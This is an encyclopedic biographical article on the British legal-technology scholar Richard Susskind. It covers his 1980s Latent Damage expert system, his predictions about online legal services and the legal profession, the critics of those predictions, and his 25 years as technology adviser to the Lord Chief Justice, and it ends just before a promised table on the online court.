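# Richard Susskind: from legal expert systems to technology adviser to the judiciary

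## Law studies, the Oxford doctorate and the Latent Damage System, 1981 to 1988

Richard Susskind (born 1961) is a British legal scholar, author and consultant who has worked on artificial intelligence and law since the early 1980s. He and the lawyer Phillip Capper built the Latent Damage System, which went on sale in 1988 as one of the first commercial expert systems for lawyers. From 1998 to 2023 he was Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary of England and Wales.

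An expert system is a program that answers questions in a narrow field by applying rules drawn from a human expert's knowledge. The rules take the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", and someone has to write them all before the program can run. The user enters the facts of a case, usually by answering questions on the screen. A general-purpose component, the inference engine, compares those facts with the rules' conditions and draws the conclusions that follow. For example, a benefits office might have a rule that any UK resident over 65 qualifies for a payment. If a clerk enters an age of 70 and an address in Leeds, the program returns "qualifies" and the rule it applied.

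Developers train large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on huge quantities of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes out the law for such a model rule by rule. It will respond to almost any question, sometimes wrongly. An expert system of the 1980s could answer only questions that its rules covered, but a user could trace exactly how it had reached a result.

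### From Glasgow to Oxford

Susskind became interested in computers and law as a law student at the University of Glasgow. In his recollections for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL, 2013), he dates this interest to 1981, the year IBM launched its personal computer. Predictions that computers would soon be everywhere convinced him that they would have an immense effect on the legal world, and he chose to write a dissertation entitled "Computers and the Judicial Process". The Society offered him student membership for £5 and everything it had ever published for another £5. The reading helped, but it also showed him how little serious academic work there was on the subject.

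Biographical accounts differ on whether he took his law degree in 1982 or 1983. The earlier year is better supported. The University of Glasgow, which awarded the degree, gives 1982 in its notice *Professor Richard Susskind appointed Commonwealth’s Special Envoy for Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and that year fits a four-year Scottish honours course begun in 1978.

In 1983 he started a doctorate at Balliol College, Oxford, under Colin Tapper, whom he calls the academic father of computers and law. He finished in 1986. That summer he lectured at the Society's conference in Warwick on the move from legal databases, which find documents, to systems that contain legal knowledge and apply it. He recalls in his piece for SCL that the audience preferred to talk about word processing. At the drinks before dinner, the judge Sir Brian Neill told Susskind that he had enjoyed his recent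 article in the *Modern Law Review*. Susskind was astonished that anyone had read the article, which was his first serious publication.

### The argument of the article and the book

The article, "Expert Systems in Law: A Jurisprudential Approach to Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning", and the book that followed a year later share a thesis about jurisprudence, the philosophy of law. James Popple, an Australian computer scientist who built his own legal expert system, quotes the central claim in *SHYSTER and the Authorization of Copyright Infringement* (1992), that "all expert systems in law necessarily make assumptions about the nature of law" and about legal reasoning.

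In *Critical note—artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, a book review from 1987, Susskind divided a lawyer's work on a problem into four tasks: assembling the facts, breaking the relevant legal sources into manageable units, fitting the particular facts under the general terms of those units, and drawing an inference. Writing a program to do any of this work requires answers to questions on which legal philosophers disagree, such as where one rule stops and the next begins, how to derive a rule from a series of judgments that never state it explicitly, and whether ordinary logic governs the step from a rule to a legal duty. Even a programmer who has read no legal philosophy answers these questions by choosing how to structure the program. Susskind concluded that the builder should answer them knowingly, before the design is fixed. He criticised the American researcher Anne Gardner,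 whose book he was reviewing, for using legal philosophy without explaining her choice of philosophers, and for leaving out Bentham, Kelsen and Raz.

The premise is hard to dispute, but the advice does not follow from it quite so directly, since a builder can make sound assumptions without having studied them. In *The Latent Damage System*, a conference paper given in Vancouver, Susskind (1989) listed eleven tasks on which legal philosophy had helped him and Capper, including choosing a suitable field, interpreting statutes and cases, and "individuating" the law, which means deciding what counts as a single rule. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool, was not persuaded that this made philosophy essential. In *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, Bench-Capon (1994) accepted that such training may well have guided Susskind and Capper, but pointed out that on the last item, the system's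 proper users and scope, Susskind had reached much the same conclusions as a computer scientist had. Popple accepted the premise but chose a different theory. He held that rules alone are inadequate for reasoning about precedents, so his program compared the facts of a new case with those of old ones.

Susskind acknowledged that rules leave a good deal out. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a Porsche, but it is uncertain whether it covers a skateboard. Philosophers call this uncertainty at the edges of ordinary words "open texture". Some cases depend on a principle, such as that nobody may profit from their own wrong, or on the purpose behind a statute. Rules also conflict, leave gaps and change over time. They can capture what Susskind called in the review "clear cases of the expert domain", which are problems that a specialist finds easy but other people usually cannot solve.

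In *Expert Systems in Law*, Susskind (1987) examined the structure of legal rules, the relation of logic to law and the nature of legal knowledge, and tested his ideas on a prototype for Scottish divorce law. He found no theoretical obstacle to rule-based systems of limited scope. Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, he set out their limits. He wrote that the user should be a lawyer or someone legally informed, that the program should serve as an assistant, not a replacement for an expert, and that nobody should expect it to reason from principle, policy or purpose.

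Susskind wrote in the book that a legal inference engine needed some deontic logic, which has special machinery for "must" and "may", and that this seemed beyond dispute. Yet the system he published the next year had none, as Bench-Capon (1989) pointed out in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*. Bench-Capon's explanation is that someone applying the law to a routine case can take what the law requires as given. Deontic logic becomes important when a judge has to choose between competing norms, and Susskind's design left those hard cases to people.

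### The Latent Damage System

Latent damage is damage that exists before anyone could reasonably discover it, such as a crack deep in a foundation. It complicates the law of limitation, which sets deadlines for starting a court claim. In *Pirelli v Oscar Faber*, a case about a cracked factory chimney, the House of Lords held that the six-year limit for a negligence claim ran from the date of the damage, so a claim could expire before the owner knew of the damage. Parliament responded with the Latent Damage Act 1986. In negligence claims that do not involve personal injury, the claimant now has six years from the damage, or three years from the date when the claimant knew or could reasonably have known enough to sue, whichever ends later. A final limit of 15 years from the negligent act overrides both periods.

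In both examples below, an engineer negligently designs the foundations of a house. The examples differ only in the date on which the owner could first have known of the damage.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | 1 March 1988 | 1 March 1988 |
| Hidden cracks form | 1 June 1990 | 1 June 1990 |
| Owner could first have known | 1 May 1997 | 1 May 2002 |
| Six years from the damage | 1 June 1996 | 1 June 1996 |
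| Three years from possible knowledge | 1 May 2000 | 1 May 2005 |
| Fifteen years from the negligent act | 1 March 2003 | 1 March 2003 |
| Deadline for the claim | 1 May 2000 | 1 March 2003 |

In version A the six years have run out before the owner could suspect anything, but the three-year period still allows a claim. In version B the three-year period would last until 2005, but the 15-year limit ends it early and leaves the owner ten months to sue. Had the cracks come to light in April 2003, the claim would have expired before anyone could have brought it. In real cases, the house may also have changed hands since the damage, or the builder may have deliberately concealed the defect, and such concealment takes the case outside both the three-year extension and the 15-year limit. For a claim in contract, time runs from the breach, not the damage.

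Capper, who was an acknowledged authority and an author of the first book on the Act, according to Bench-Capon, supplied the expertise. The knowledge engineer in such a project draws out what the expert knows and puts it into a form that a program can use. Most of the rules came from case law, which needed considerable processing. Someone had to work out what a line of judgments together established and restate it as conditions and a conclusion. A much simplified version of the result might be: if the negligent act is more than 15 years old, the claim is too late; otherwise, if the damage is less than six years old, the claim is in time; otherwise, it depends on the date of knowledge.

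The two men encoded the rules in Crystal, a "shell", which is a ready-made inference engine to which the buyer adds knowledge. Crystal supported only propositional logic, which treats a statement such as "the damage occurred more than six years ago" as a single unit that is either true or false, and cannot express general rules about all houses or all owners. This was apparently enough for advising on one claim at a time.

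Susskind and Capper designed the system for a competent lawyer who knew negligence law but had rarely, if ever, met a latent damage problem. The lawyer answered questions about the case and could see what followed from each answer. When a question called for legal judgement, the lawyer had to provide it. In version A above, the program could work out 1 May 2000 from the dates, but a lawyer would still have to decide that 1 May 1997 was the day a reasonable owner would have known.

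Susskind estimated that a lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act and its implications, and that the system gave a solution within five to ten minutes. This was a developer's estimate, not the result of a trial. Bench-Capon thought that, if anything, it undersold the system, because the program's answers had sometimes surprised Capper, who then decided on reflection that they were right. A person who has stated every rule correctly can still miss what the rules imply when many apply at once, but a program will not skip any of them.

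Butterworths published the system as *Latent Damage Law*, a hardback book with two floppy disks in a packet at the back, and would not sell the text and disks separately. A 1988 advertisement gave the price as £64.50 and specified an IBM-compatible computer with at least 640 kilobytes of memory. The book described the system's development and included an installation guide and sample problems in an appendix.

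### Two million paths and a claim to be first

Susskind has often described the system by its size. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he calls it a huge decision tree with over two million paths through it. The construction lawyer Stacy Sinclair gives the same figure but credits it to Susskind, so the two accounts amount to one source. The number is plausible. A path is one complete sequence of answers from the opening question to a conclusion, and each extra yes-or-no question can double the total. Twenty-one such questions in a row produce 2,097,152 paths. The real tree was surely less regular, since some answers make later questions irrelevant, but nobody had to write out each path separately. A fairly compact set of rules can cover that many combinations of facts, which makes it easy for a human reader to get lost in the rules.

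In the same interview, Susskind says he thinks the Latent Damage System was the world's first commercial AI system for lawyers. His writing from the period gives the claim some support. In 1987 he found commercially viable expert systems in law "exceptionally thin on the ground", and the best-known projects of the time, such as Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN in the United States and Imperial College's encoding of the British Nationality Act, were research. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, a hostile history, names the Latent Damage System among the few that became publicly accessible, while many others never became available for testing. Britain's social security department had a working system that forecast retirement pensions, but clerks used it in-house and it was not for sale.

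Susskind himself, however, dated the start of commercial exploitation to 1985. He also counted document assembly programs, which build a contract or a will from a lawyer's answers, as a class of expert system. In 1990 he reported that in the United States these programs were already an exception to the generally low returns. If they count as AI, the claim that the Latent Damage System was first is doubtful. The claim is much stronger if it is limited to packaged programs that diagnose a legal problem, and Butterworths advertised the system only as the first package of its kind.

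### The critics, and why such systems did not spread

Philip Leith began a doctorate on legal expert systems in a computer science department around 1981, lost faith in them, and moved to a law school in Belfast. He objects that such systems depended on a view of law as a core of settled rules that an expert can recite and a technician can encode. He blames this view on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's influence on the law schools of the day. Leith argues that in practice legal positions develop in conflict with each other, as each side presses its own evidence and reading of the law, and he finds the idea of two advocates waving rival printouts in court ludicrous. The barristers whom he and his colleague John Morison interviewed valued procedural know-how above knowledge of the rules, and one of them thought that almost every case depended on the judge.

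Susskind answered this criticism only in general terms. In 1990 he acknowledged that some theorists thought such systems distorted and oversimplified legal problem-solving, but he named none of them and fell back on the systems' limited scope, as assistants for lawyers that worked from rules alone. Bench-Capon had given a better answer in 1989, arguing that the contested cases that reach court give a misleading picture of law as a whole, because officials and clerks decide enormous numbers of tax, benefit and employment matters by routinely applying rules, and lawyers see only the rare or novel ones.

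Both sides are partly right about latent damage. The deadlines are a matter of arithmetic, which an advocate can't change. But parties do dispute when the owner could reasonably have known of the cracks, and the program left that question to the user. This defends the system against the charge of falsifying the law, but it also means the program didn't help with the question a client would pay a lawyer to judge.

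Bench-Capon's own criticism concerned engineering. He called systems of this type "shallow", because each rule condenses what an expert has gathered from many sources and has no straightforward link back to the statute. He preferred to paraphrase the legislation clause by clause, so that when Parliament amends a section, the programmer can replace the matching rule. In a shallow system the effect of that section may be scattered over a dozen rules, and only the expert may know which. He conceded that no real paraphrase was perfectly faithful, and he otherwise admired the Latent Damage System. There would also have been less legislation to paraphrase in an area of law made up mostly of cases. Susskind partly addressed the criticism in 1990, when he urged developers to record the contents of every system in diagrams called "knowledge base maps" to help with maintenance. He admitted in the same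 paper that the field had no settled method and no good way to test whether a system's knowledge was reliable.

Those admissions are part of his list of six obstacles to the spread of such systems. Few people had training in both law and computing. Few experts would give up the chargeable hours a project required. Developers lacked a method, suitable software tools and reliable quality control, and no court had yet decided who was liable when an expert system gave bad advice. Leith adds that builders seldom asked what lawyers wanted. He thinks the money came from elsewhere, mainly from the Alvey Programme, a government scheme that put £200 million of public funds into computing research in the 1980s.

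The economics probably mattered more than the philosophy. The pension system handled over 300,000 cases a year and recovered its development cost in less than a year, and Bench-Capon attributed its viability to that volume. Few lawyers outside a small group of specialists ever dealt with latent damage, so a firm had little reason to buy a program for a problem that might come up once in several years. The rules for latent damage also would not help an expert and a knowledge engineer build a system for, say, the law of leases, so each new field meant paying for the whole exercise again. In 1990 Susskind reported a general expectation that AI would begin to deliver substantial business benefits during the coming decade. By 2000, according to Leith, most people in the field had given up the term "legal expert system" and spoke more cautiously of "decision support".

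## Consulting, books and academic posts

In September 1986, two years before the Latent Damage System went on sale, Susskind left Oxford to develop expert systems in tax at Ernst & Whinney, the accountancy firm that later became Ernst & Young. Tax was probably a better commercial prospect than latent damage, since many of a large accountancy firm's clients raise the same questions. By 1990 he had moved to the law firm Masons. He recalls in his piece for SCL that he felt more comfortable within the legal profession.

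New Law Journal's *Lawyers honoured in New Year's list* (2024) describes Susskind as a former partner of Pinsent Masons, which is probably a mistake. The author's note to a paper he based on a January 1990 report for the Council of Europe calls him Special Advisor on Law and Information Technology at Masons, and his later biographies mention no partnership. Masons became Pinsent Masons through a merger in 2004, when Susskind had been an independent consultant since 1997.

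On his website, Richard Susskind offers law firms and other organisations advice on market trends, coaching for their leaders, research into what their clients think, and ghostwriting. He also sits on firms' boards and committees as an outside member, and gives about 100 talks a year. In-house legal departments hire him too. From 2003 to 2008 he chaired the British government's Advisory Panel on Public Sector Information, which advised ministers on how businesses could reuse official information.

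Some of this work gave him a stake in the changes he predicted, though that doesn't make his forecasts wrong. According to *Richard Susskind OBE*, published by the speakers' agency NMP Live, he chaired the advisory board of Integreon, which takes on outsourced legal work, and sat on the advisory board of Lyceum Capital, a private equity firm that invested in legal businesses.

### Online guidance and unmet demand

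In *The Future of Law* (1996), Susskind turned to the internet to pursue the aim of the expert systems, which was to make scarce legal knowledge widely available. He argued that people would get legal guidance from online services alongside conventional lawyers, not necessarily in place of them. Online guidance can serve any number of people once it is written, so the price to each can be very low, whereas a lawyer advising in person can sell each hour only once. Low prices would bring in people who never consult a lawyer, such as a tenant who would have to pay a solicitor more than £400 to recover a £400 deposit from a landlord. Susskind called this unmet demand the "latent legal market".

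In *Interview with Richard Susskind*, he told Eastham (1998), the editor of the Society's magazine, that society would take 15 or 20 years to get fully into the information age and that the whole change would take about 50. He also distinguished automation from innovation. Automation speeds up existing work, as when a firm emails its letters of advice. Innovation makes new kinds of service possible, such as letting clients question a firm's knowledge directly, without a lawyer present.

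Two of his predictions from this period came true fairly quickly. He wrote in the book that email would become the main way lawyers and clients communicated. According to practicePRO's *Book Review* (2016), the Law Society of England and Wales responded that he did not understand confidentiality and was bringing the profession into disrepute. In 1998 he predicted that within 15 years the internet would be "the natural first port of call for information or guidance on all matters". Only 39 per cent of solicitors then had internet access at home or at work, and the Law Society charged £4 for half an hour online in its reading room. Michael Cross, news editor of the Law Gazette, judged in 2023 that the forecast had come true well before the deadline.

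Susskind had also set a stricter test, telling Eastham that the information age would have arrived when technology gave people all the information they needed and nothing else. This had not happened by 2015, when someone who searched the web for help with a legal problem still got pages of links to sort through.

His best early evidence came from two large London law firms. Linklaters launched Blue Flag in August 1996 to guide investment banks through financial regulation in Europe. Clifford Chance followed with NextLaw, which covered data protection law in 30 jurisdictions. Both led the client through questions to identify the problem, much like the Latent Damage System. Davidson reported in The Lawyer that Blue Flag had 10,000 pages covering 23 countries. It cost £3,000 to £5,000 a year plus £1,200 to £2,000 per country, so a bank active in five countries would have paid £9,000 to £15,000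 a year. The Linklaters partner in charge thought Blue Flag could meet about 80 per cent of a user's legal needs.

Susskind told Eastham that what many people had regarded as science fiction was now a commercial reality, though he did not claim to have inspired it. Blue Flag cannot have owed much to the book, which had appeared only a few months earlier. According to Euromoney's *flying the blue flag worldwide*, Linklaters launched Blue Flag because new European directives were letting investment banks operate across borders, and the banks needed advice on more than English law.

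Few firms made money this way. *An e-change for law firms* (Page, 2000) reported that Blue Flag was profitable by February 2000, and Linklaters was still adding to it in 2007. But the trade magazine Legal IT, quoted in Prism Legal's *wither online legal services*, found that Blue Flag was the only major service of its kind to have turned a profit, and that most firms had quietly retired theirs soon after the dotcom crash. Another Legal IT article, quoted by Binary Law, said that firms that had ignored online business were losing no significant revenue. Susskind was right that lawyers could deliver guidance online, but the early services sold mainly to banks, which already had lawyers, and did little for the tenant with the lost deposit.

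*Transforming the Law* (2000) collects 13 essays written over 20 years, including some on expert systems. Harris (2001) reports in *Richard Susskind* that Susskind intended it partly to update the earlier book's predictions. He expected traditional advisers to keep complex, valuable work, while firms broke routine tasks down into systems that clients could use directly. He also advised lawyers to "think backwards" by starting from clients' fundamental needs and designing the service to fit them.

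### From bespoke work to commodity

This advice became the basis of *The End of Lawyers?* (2008). Susskind illustrates it with a power-tool manufacturer that shows recruits a picture of a drill and asks whether this is what the company sells. It then shows them a neat hole in a wall, because that is what customers want. He draws the same contrast in law between process (how the lawyer works) and outcome (the result the client wants). For example, a client who wants a valid contract may not care whether a lawyer wrote it.

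Joshua Rozenberg, reviewing the book for the Law Gazette, described five steps that Susskind expected legal services, such as drafting an employment contract, to pass through.

| Step | How the employer gets the contract |
|---|---|
| Bespoke | A lawyer drafts it from a blank sheet |
| Standardised | A lawyer adapts the firm's standard paragraphs |
| Systematised | The firm's staff answer prompts, and a program assembles the text |
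| Packaged | The employer answers the prompts directly, using the firm's system |
| Commodity | Several suppliers offer an equivalent system |

At the last step, competition pushes the price towards the cost of supplying one more copy, which on the web is almost nothing. A law firm should therefore try to stop at the packaged stage, where it can still charge. Susskind later wrote in *Tomorrow's Lawyers* that lawyers would not profit from commoditised law but that it would greatly widen access to justice. In a letter printed in the Law Gazette, a lawyer called the whole prediction "utter tosh", arguing that employment law is too complicated for a lay person to draft a contract safely and that home-made wills regularly end in disaster. This is a fair warning about people drafting documents from scratch, but it applies less to the packaged version, in which lawyers have written the questions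 and the text.

Most legal jobs are too mixed to move along the path whole, so Susskind proposed splitting them into parts first. In a talk in Dublin, reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Power shift away from supply side in legal services* (2018), he divided a lawsuit into strategy and tactics, negotiation, advocacy, document review, legal research, litigation support and electronic disclosure. He then asked how each part could be done most efficiently.

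Suppose a manufacturer sues a supplier over faulty parts, and the case takes 1,000 hours of lawyers' time at £300 an hour, or £300,000. If 600 of those hours are spent reading emails to see which are relevant, an outsourcing company might do that part for £50 an hour. The bill would fall to £150,000, and the lawyers would still handle strategy, negotiation and advocacy. Software might reduce the cost of the reading further.

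Susskind predicted that lawyers who could not name a distinctive skill of their own would find "their days are numbered". He also expected new jobs to appear, as he wrote in *Legal profession is on the brink of fundamental change*, an extract from the book. Rozenberg lists some of them, such as the legal knowledge engineer, who designs the standard products, and the legal risk manager, who prevents disputes. Susskind writes in the extract that after his talks, lawyers often told him they agreed with everything he had said, except as it applied to their own field.

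Artificial intelligence has only a small part in *The End of Lawyers?*. Cross found little more than a passing reference to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. This is a striking omission for someone with a doctorate on AI and law. It probably reflects what Susskind had learned about expert systems, and few people in 2008 foresaw what would replace them. The technologies he expected to disrupt lawyers included automated document assembly, online legal marketplaces and "embedded legal knowledge", which means building a legal rule into a machine or process so that it applies automatically, as in a car that will not start until the driver passes a breath test.

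*Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013, with new editions in 2017 and 2023) introduces these ideas to people starting out in law. By the third edition, Susskind was also predicting online courts, global legal businesses built on AI, and legal training in virtual reality.

### What became of splitting the work

In a 2006 interview with Rupert White for the Law Gazette, Susskind said that firms that kept the old model might fail within about 20 years, or by around 2026. He found it "unimaginable" that a great deal of legal work would not become a commodity within 20 or 30 years. He expected banks and similar companies to move into legal services, but thought barristers with truly bespoke work would see little change for 20 to 25 years.

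Susskind himself has given the most damaging assessment of his progress so far. In *Vertically Integrated Legal Service* (2021), published in The Practice, he and Neville Eisenberg, a former senior partner of the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, wrote that 15 years of splitting up legal work had not brought clients the savings they wanted. Businesses other than traditional law firms had about $13 billion, or just over 1.5 per cent, of a world market of $850 billion to $900 billion. Of these businesses, only those that search documents for lawsuits had grown very large.

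They gave several reasons. Few people know how to divide a case into packages, pick a supplier for each, check the results and reassemble them on time. Clients worry that something will be missed when several suppliers share the work, and prefer to deal with one. The main reason was that routine work contains more law than Susskind had assumed. In the lawsuit above, someone reading emails at £50 an hour will eventually find one raising a legal question that the instructions do not cover. A small claim can also depend on a very hard point of law. Susskind and Eisenberg concluded that a lawyer needs to be involved in every legal job, even when most of the hours are spent on process, and that one organisation should supply the lawyers, the process and the technology together for a fixed fee.

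This was a substantial retreat, and Susskind deserves some credit for making it in public. Eisenberg had a commercial interest in the conclusion because, as Legal Futures' *Susskind* noted, he ran a service that combined high-volume legal work with specialist advice. The contracts specialist Ken Adams thought the retreat unnecessary, replying in *The Role of Lawyers in Disaggregated Contracts Work* that Susskind and Eisenberg's view of contract work was at odds with his experience and with what the company LegalSifter was doing. Susskind and Eisenberg published their article the year before ChatGPT came out, and wrote in it that supervising document work was a lawyer's job "for now at least".

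### *The Future of the Professions* and its critics

In 2015 Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, extended the argument to doctors, teachers, accountants, architects, clergy and others. Under what they call the "grand bargain", society gives each profession a monopoly over certain work in return for expert and trustworthy service. In their view the bargain is failing, chiefly because most people cannot afford the best experts. They describe two futures. In the nearer one, professionals use technology to work much as they do now, but more efficiently. In the more distant one, increasingly capable machines gradually take over, and "we will neither need nor want professionals" to work as they did in the twentieth century. The Susskinds published an updated edition in 2022, a year after the retreat on legal work. The two positions are compatible only because the Susskinds give no date for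 the second future, and the reviewer for Jotwell found them elusive about the timing.

Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, tried to replace such open-ended claims with a measurement. For *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), they used law firms' invoices to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015, which recorded the hours spent on each kind of task. They sorted the tasks by how much existing software could reduce the time needed. These are the figures for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

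| Tasks | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Reduction in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 points |
| Legal analysis, research, drafting, due diligence, case administration | 39.0% | 19% | 7.4 points |
| Legal writing, court work, fact-finding, advising, negotiation and similar | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 points |

The total is roughly 13 per cent of lawyers' hours or, if firms took five years to adopt the software, about 2.5 per cent a year. The figure for document review fits especially poorly with the usual account of splitting up lawsuits. Firms had already passed much of that work to cheaper contract lawyers, which left little to automate. If review took 41 of the 1,000 hours in the example above rather than 600, outsourcing it would save about £10,000 instead of £150,000.

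The invoices leave out contract lawyers and solo practitioners, who make up about 40 per cent of American lawyers. The savings are also rough, since Remus and Levy took the 19 and 5 per cent figures from studies of a bank and of electronic medical records. More importantly, they assumed that computers could do little with unstructured language, which language models have since disproved. If legal analysis and writing moved into the 85 per cent group, the same arithmetic would give about 42 per cent. This is only an illustration, but it shows how heavily the result depends on the technology of 2017. Remus and Levy admitted that their method might underestimate radical innovation. They added that people who predict such innovation should explain their reasoning, because an appeal to an undefined future cannot be proved or refuted.

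In *Automating the Professions*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2016) argues that the Susskinds confuse a professional's role with the delivery of expertise. Better software does not remove this objection. A lawyer owes loyalty to the client and honesty to the court, and sometimes has to decide how far one duty limits the other. A doctor may have to weigh a longer life against a better one. A machine has no single measure of success to maximise in these cases, and Pasquale thinks a human being should be directly responsible for the choice. He adds that professions partly govern themselves, which protects values that an employer or software company might sacrifice to cut costs.

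Pasquale also accuses the Susskinds of assuming a fixed amount of legal work, so that any work machines do is lost to people. The Susskinds had anticipated this objection. They accept that automation creates new tasks, but say machines may be better placed to do those too. Pasquale answers that people may be better placed, and neither side can win an argument this general. Remus and Levy have some evidence. Lawyers and managers told them that software had taken over parts of document review, but that the volume of documents had grown enough to keep employment steady.

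In Dublin, Susskind addressed professional judgement by asking what problem it solves. He thinks people consult professionals because they face uncertainty, and that clients will prefer a system trained on past cases if it predicts results better than lawyers do. This is persuasive when clients want to know whether they will win, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether to tell the court about a damaging document, which is not a question about probability. Near the end of the book, the Susskinds do accept that law and policy must settle some moral questions, such as whether an automated life-support system may end treatment. They treat such dilemmas as exceptions, while Pasquale thinks they arise throughout everyday practice. He gives examples but no count of how often they occur.

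The psychologist Howard Gardner disagreed with several of the book's claims, and the Susskinds came to his house to discuss them. In The Good Project's *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind*, he accepts that technology will disrupt most professions and that people who cannot afford experts will be better off. He still worries about who will own the systems and whether anyone will be able to hold their designers accountable. He also expects new professions to form around problems nobody can yet foresee.

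### Offices, professorships and honours

Susskind joined the council of the Society for Computers and Law in March 1987 and became vice-chairman the next year. At a strategy meeting in February 1989, he suggested that the Society, which had concentrated on how lawyers use computers, might also cover technology law. This later became a large part of its work.

| Body | Post and dates | Late 2026 |
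|---|---|---|
| Society for Computers and Law | Vice-chairman 1988–1990, chairman 1990–1992, president since 2011 | President |
| University of Strathclyde | Visiting professor from 1990, part-time professor since 2001 | Professor |
| Gresham College, London | Professor of Law 2000–2004, honorary professor 2004–2010 | Emeritus professor |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Visiting professor since 2009, advisory board 2002–2022 | Visiting professor |
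| University College London (UCL) | Honorary professor, dates uncertain | Unconfirmed |

The best evidence for the last column is the Society for Computers and Law's profile, *Professor Richard Susskind CBE KC (Hon)*, which credits him with 45 years of work on legal technology. Counting from 1981, that dates the profile to 2026. It lists the presidency and the chairs at Strathclyde, Gresham and Oxford, but not his UCL title. That title appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Richard Susskind OBE*, which was written before he left the judicial post in 2023.

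He received an OBE in the New Year Honours of 2000 for services to information technology in the law and to the administration of justice. According to the Society, the King approved his appointment as an honorary King's Counsel in 2022, but his website gives the year of appointment as 2023. He became a CBE in the New Year Honours of 2025. New Law Journal reported this on 31 December 2024, although a trade report places it in the Birthday Honours, which come out in June.

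## Technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, 1998 to 2023

Lord Bingham, then Lord Chief Justice, appointed Susskind as Technology Adviser in 1998. Susskind held the post for 25 years, until December 2023. Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future* lists the six chief justices he advised: Lords Bingham, Woolf, Phillips, Judge, Thomas and Burnett.

*Richard Susskind steps down as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice*, the announcement by the Judiciary of England and Wales, credits him with giving advice, not with running or approving anything. He was also a consultant, author and professor throughout, so he can hardly have worked as adviser full time. Ministers controlled the money and the legislation, the courts service (now HM Courts and Tribunals Service, or HMCTS) bought and ran the systems, and judges decided how to hear their cases.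 Susskind did not always speak for the judges. In 2019, giving evidence for the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Court and tribunal reforms* (2019), he told MPs that he was appearing "on my own account".

### The courts in 1998

Susskind already knew the courts' technology well. He describes its early history in the Society for Computers and Law's *IT in the Civil Justice System of England and Wales* (1999). In 1990 he joined a committee where judges, lawyers and officials compared their plans for computers, though it had no power to carry them out. Soon afterwards he helped write a standard for storing case documents electronically in construction and technology disputes, because law firms kept arguing over whose software was best. In 1995 Lord Woolf made him IT adviser to his review of civil court procedure.

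Woolf wanted judges to manage the progress of larger cases, and smaller cases to follow fixed timetables. Both changes required software to track deadlines. The new rules took effect on 26 April 1999, but the software was not ready, and the courts service reportedly planned to put 60 extra administrators on the work. Susskind defended starting without it. He wrote that almost all major IT projects are late, and that tying the reform to this one would have led people to cut corners on testing and training.

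Susskind reported in 1999 that about half of the thousand or so judges in England were using computers at the end of 1998. However, there was no connection between their machines, the courts' files and the lawyers. When he left the post, he recalled that the judiciary had begun the period with "almost no basic technology", which is slightly exaggerated.

### The civil.justice paper

In September 1998 the Lord Chancellor's Department published a consultation paper, *civil.justice*, which looked 5 to 15 years ahead. A minister, Geoff Hoon, chaired the group behind it, and Susskind was one of four members from outside the department and the courts service. None of the members was a practising lawyer. Susskind told Eastham that this was deliberate, because 30 or 40 interested parties might have claimed a seat. They could all reply to the consultation instead, he said.

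The group listed 16 common assumptions about civil justice and questioned each one. One was that courts must work in physical courtrooms, and the group asked whether a court is a service or a place. Another was that civil justice means resolving disputes, not avoiding them.

The department sent the paper to more than 850 organisations and received about 60 replies. Susskind sorted most of them into two camps. One, made up entirely of lawyers and judges, thought the system was in good shape and needed technology only to make it slightly more efficient. The other, which included court users, publishers and IT specialists, thought it needed fundamental change. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *civil.justice Conference* (1998), officials had heard complaints by that December that some people would lack the equipment or the ability to use it, and that the proposals needed more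 economic analysis. Susskind was still answering the complaint about access in 2020.

The government published a follow-up paper in June 2000 and based a modernisation programme on it, but the programme was short of money. In a speech that the Society for Computers and Law published as *IT and the London Civil Courts*, a senior judge blamed the Treasury, which expected litigants to pay for the whole civil system through court fees. The judge had a budget of £75 million, of which about £30 million went on basic equipment for some 55 court centres.

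### Three roles for technology

Soon after his appointment, Susskind predicted three roles for technology in the justice system. In Cross's summary for the Law Gazette, it would be dependable infrastructure, an online resource for lawyers, and a way to access the courts through video links and electronic filing. Cross wrote in 2023 that "only a real curmudgeon" would deny that these predictions had generally come true.

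Susskind's own version, in *The Electronic Pillars of Justice*, is harder to satisfy. He classes video meetings with judges and electronic filing as services for lawyers and other paying users. The third role is free public access to the law, including online guidance for anyone with a legal problem.

Susskind expected nearly all of the more than half a million people working in English justice to be able to communicate electronically within two years, but the infrastructure arrived late. Dame Hazel Genn, a professor who studies civil justice, gave evidence alongside him for the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Constitutional implications of Covid-19* (2020). She said that when the pandemic closed courtrooms in 2020, the courts had started from "virtually below sea level". Most judges had no training in remote hearings, she added, and part-time judges had no equipment for them.

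The online resource exists in part. Lawyers file complex High Court cases through the CE-File system. In July 2025, in evidence published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice), said he wanted to replace CE-File. He also said it was a priority to continue creating a "pre-court digital justice system" to help people before they start a claim, which is close to the public access Susskind had proposed a quarter of a century earlier.

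### The online court, tier by tier

In April 2014 the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts, asked Susskind to chair a group on resolving disputes online. In its report, *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (February 2015), the group proposed a new service, HM Online Court, for claims under £25,000. Binary Law's *The Online Court and the digitisation of justice* reports that the group considered existing procedure "too costly, too slow, and too complex", especially for people without lawyers.

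The table takes the tenant with the £400 deposit through all three tiers. The facts and the sums are invented.

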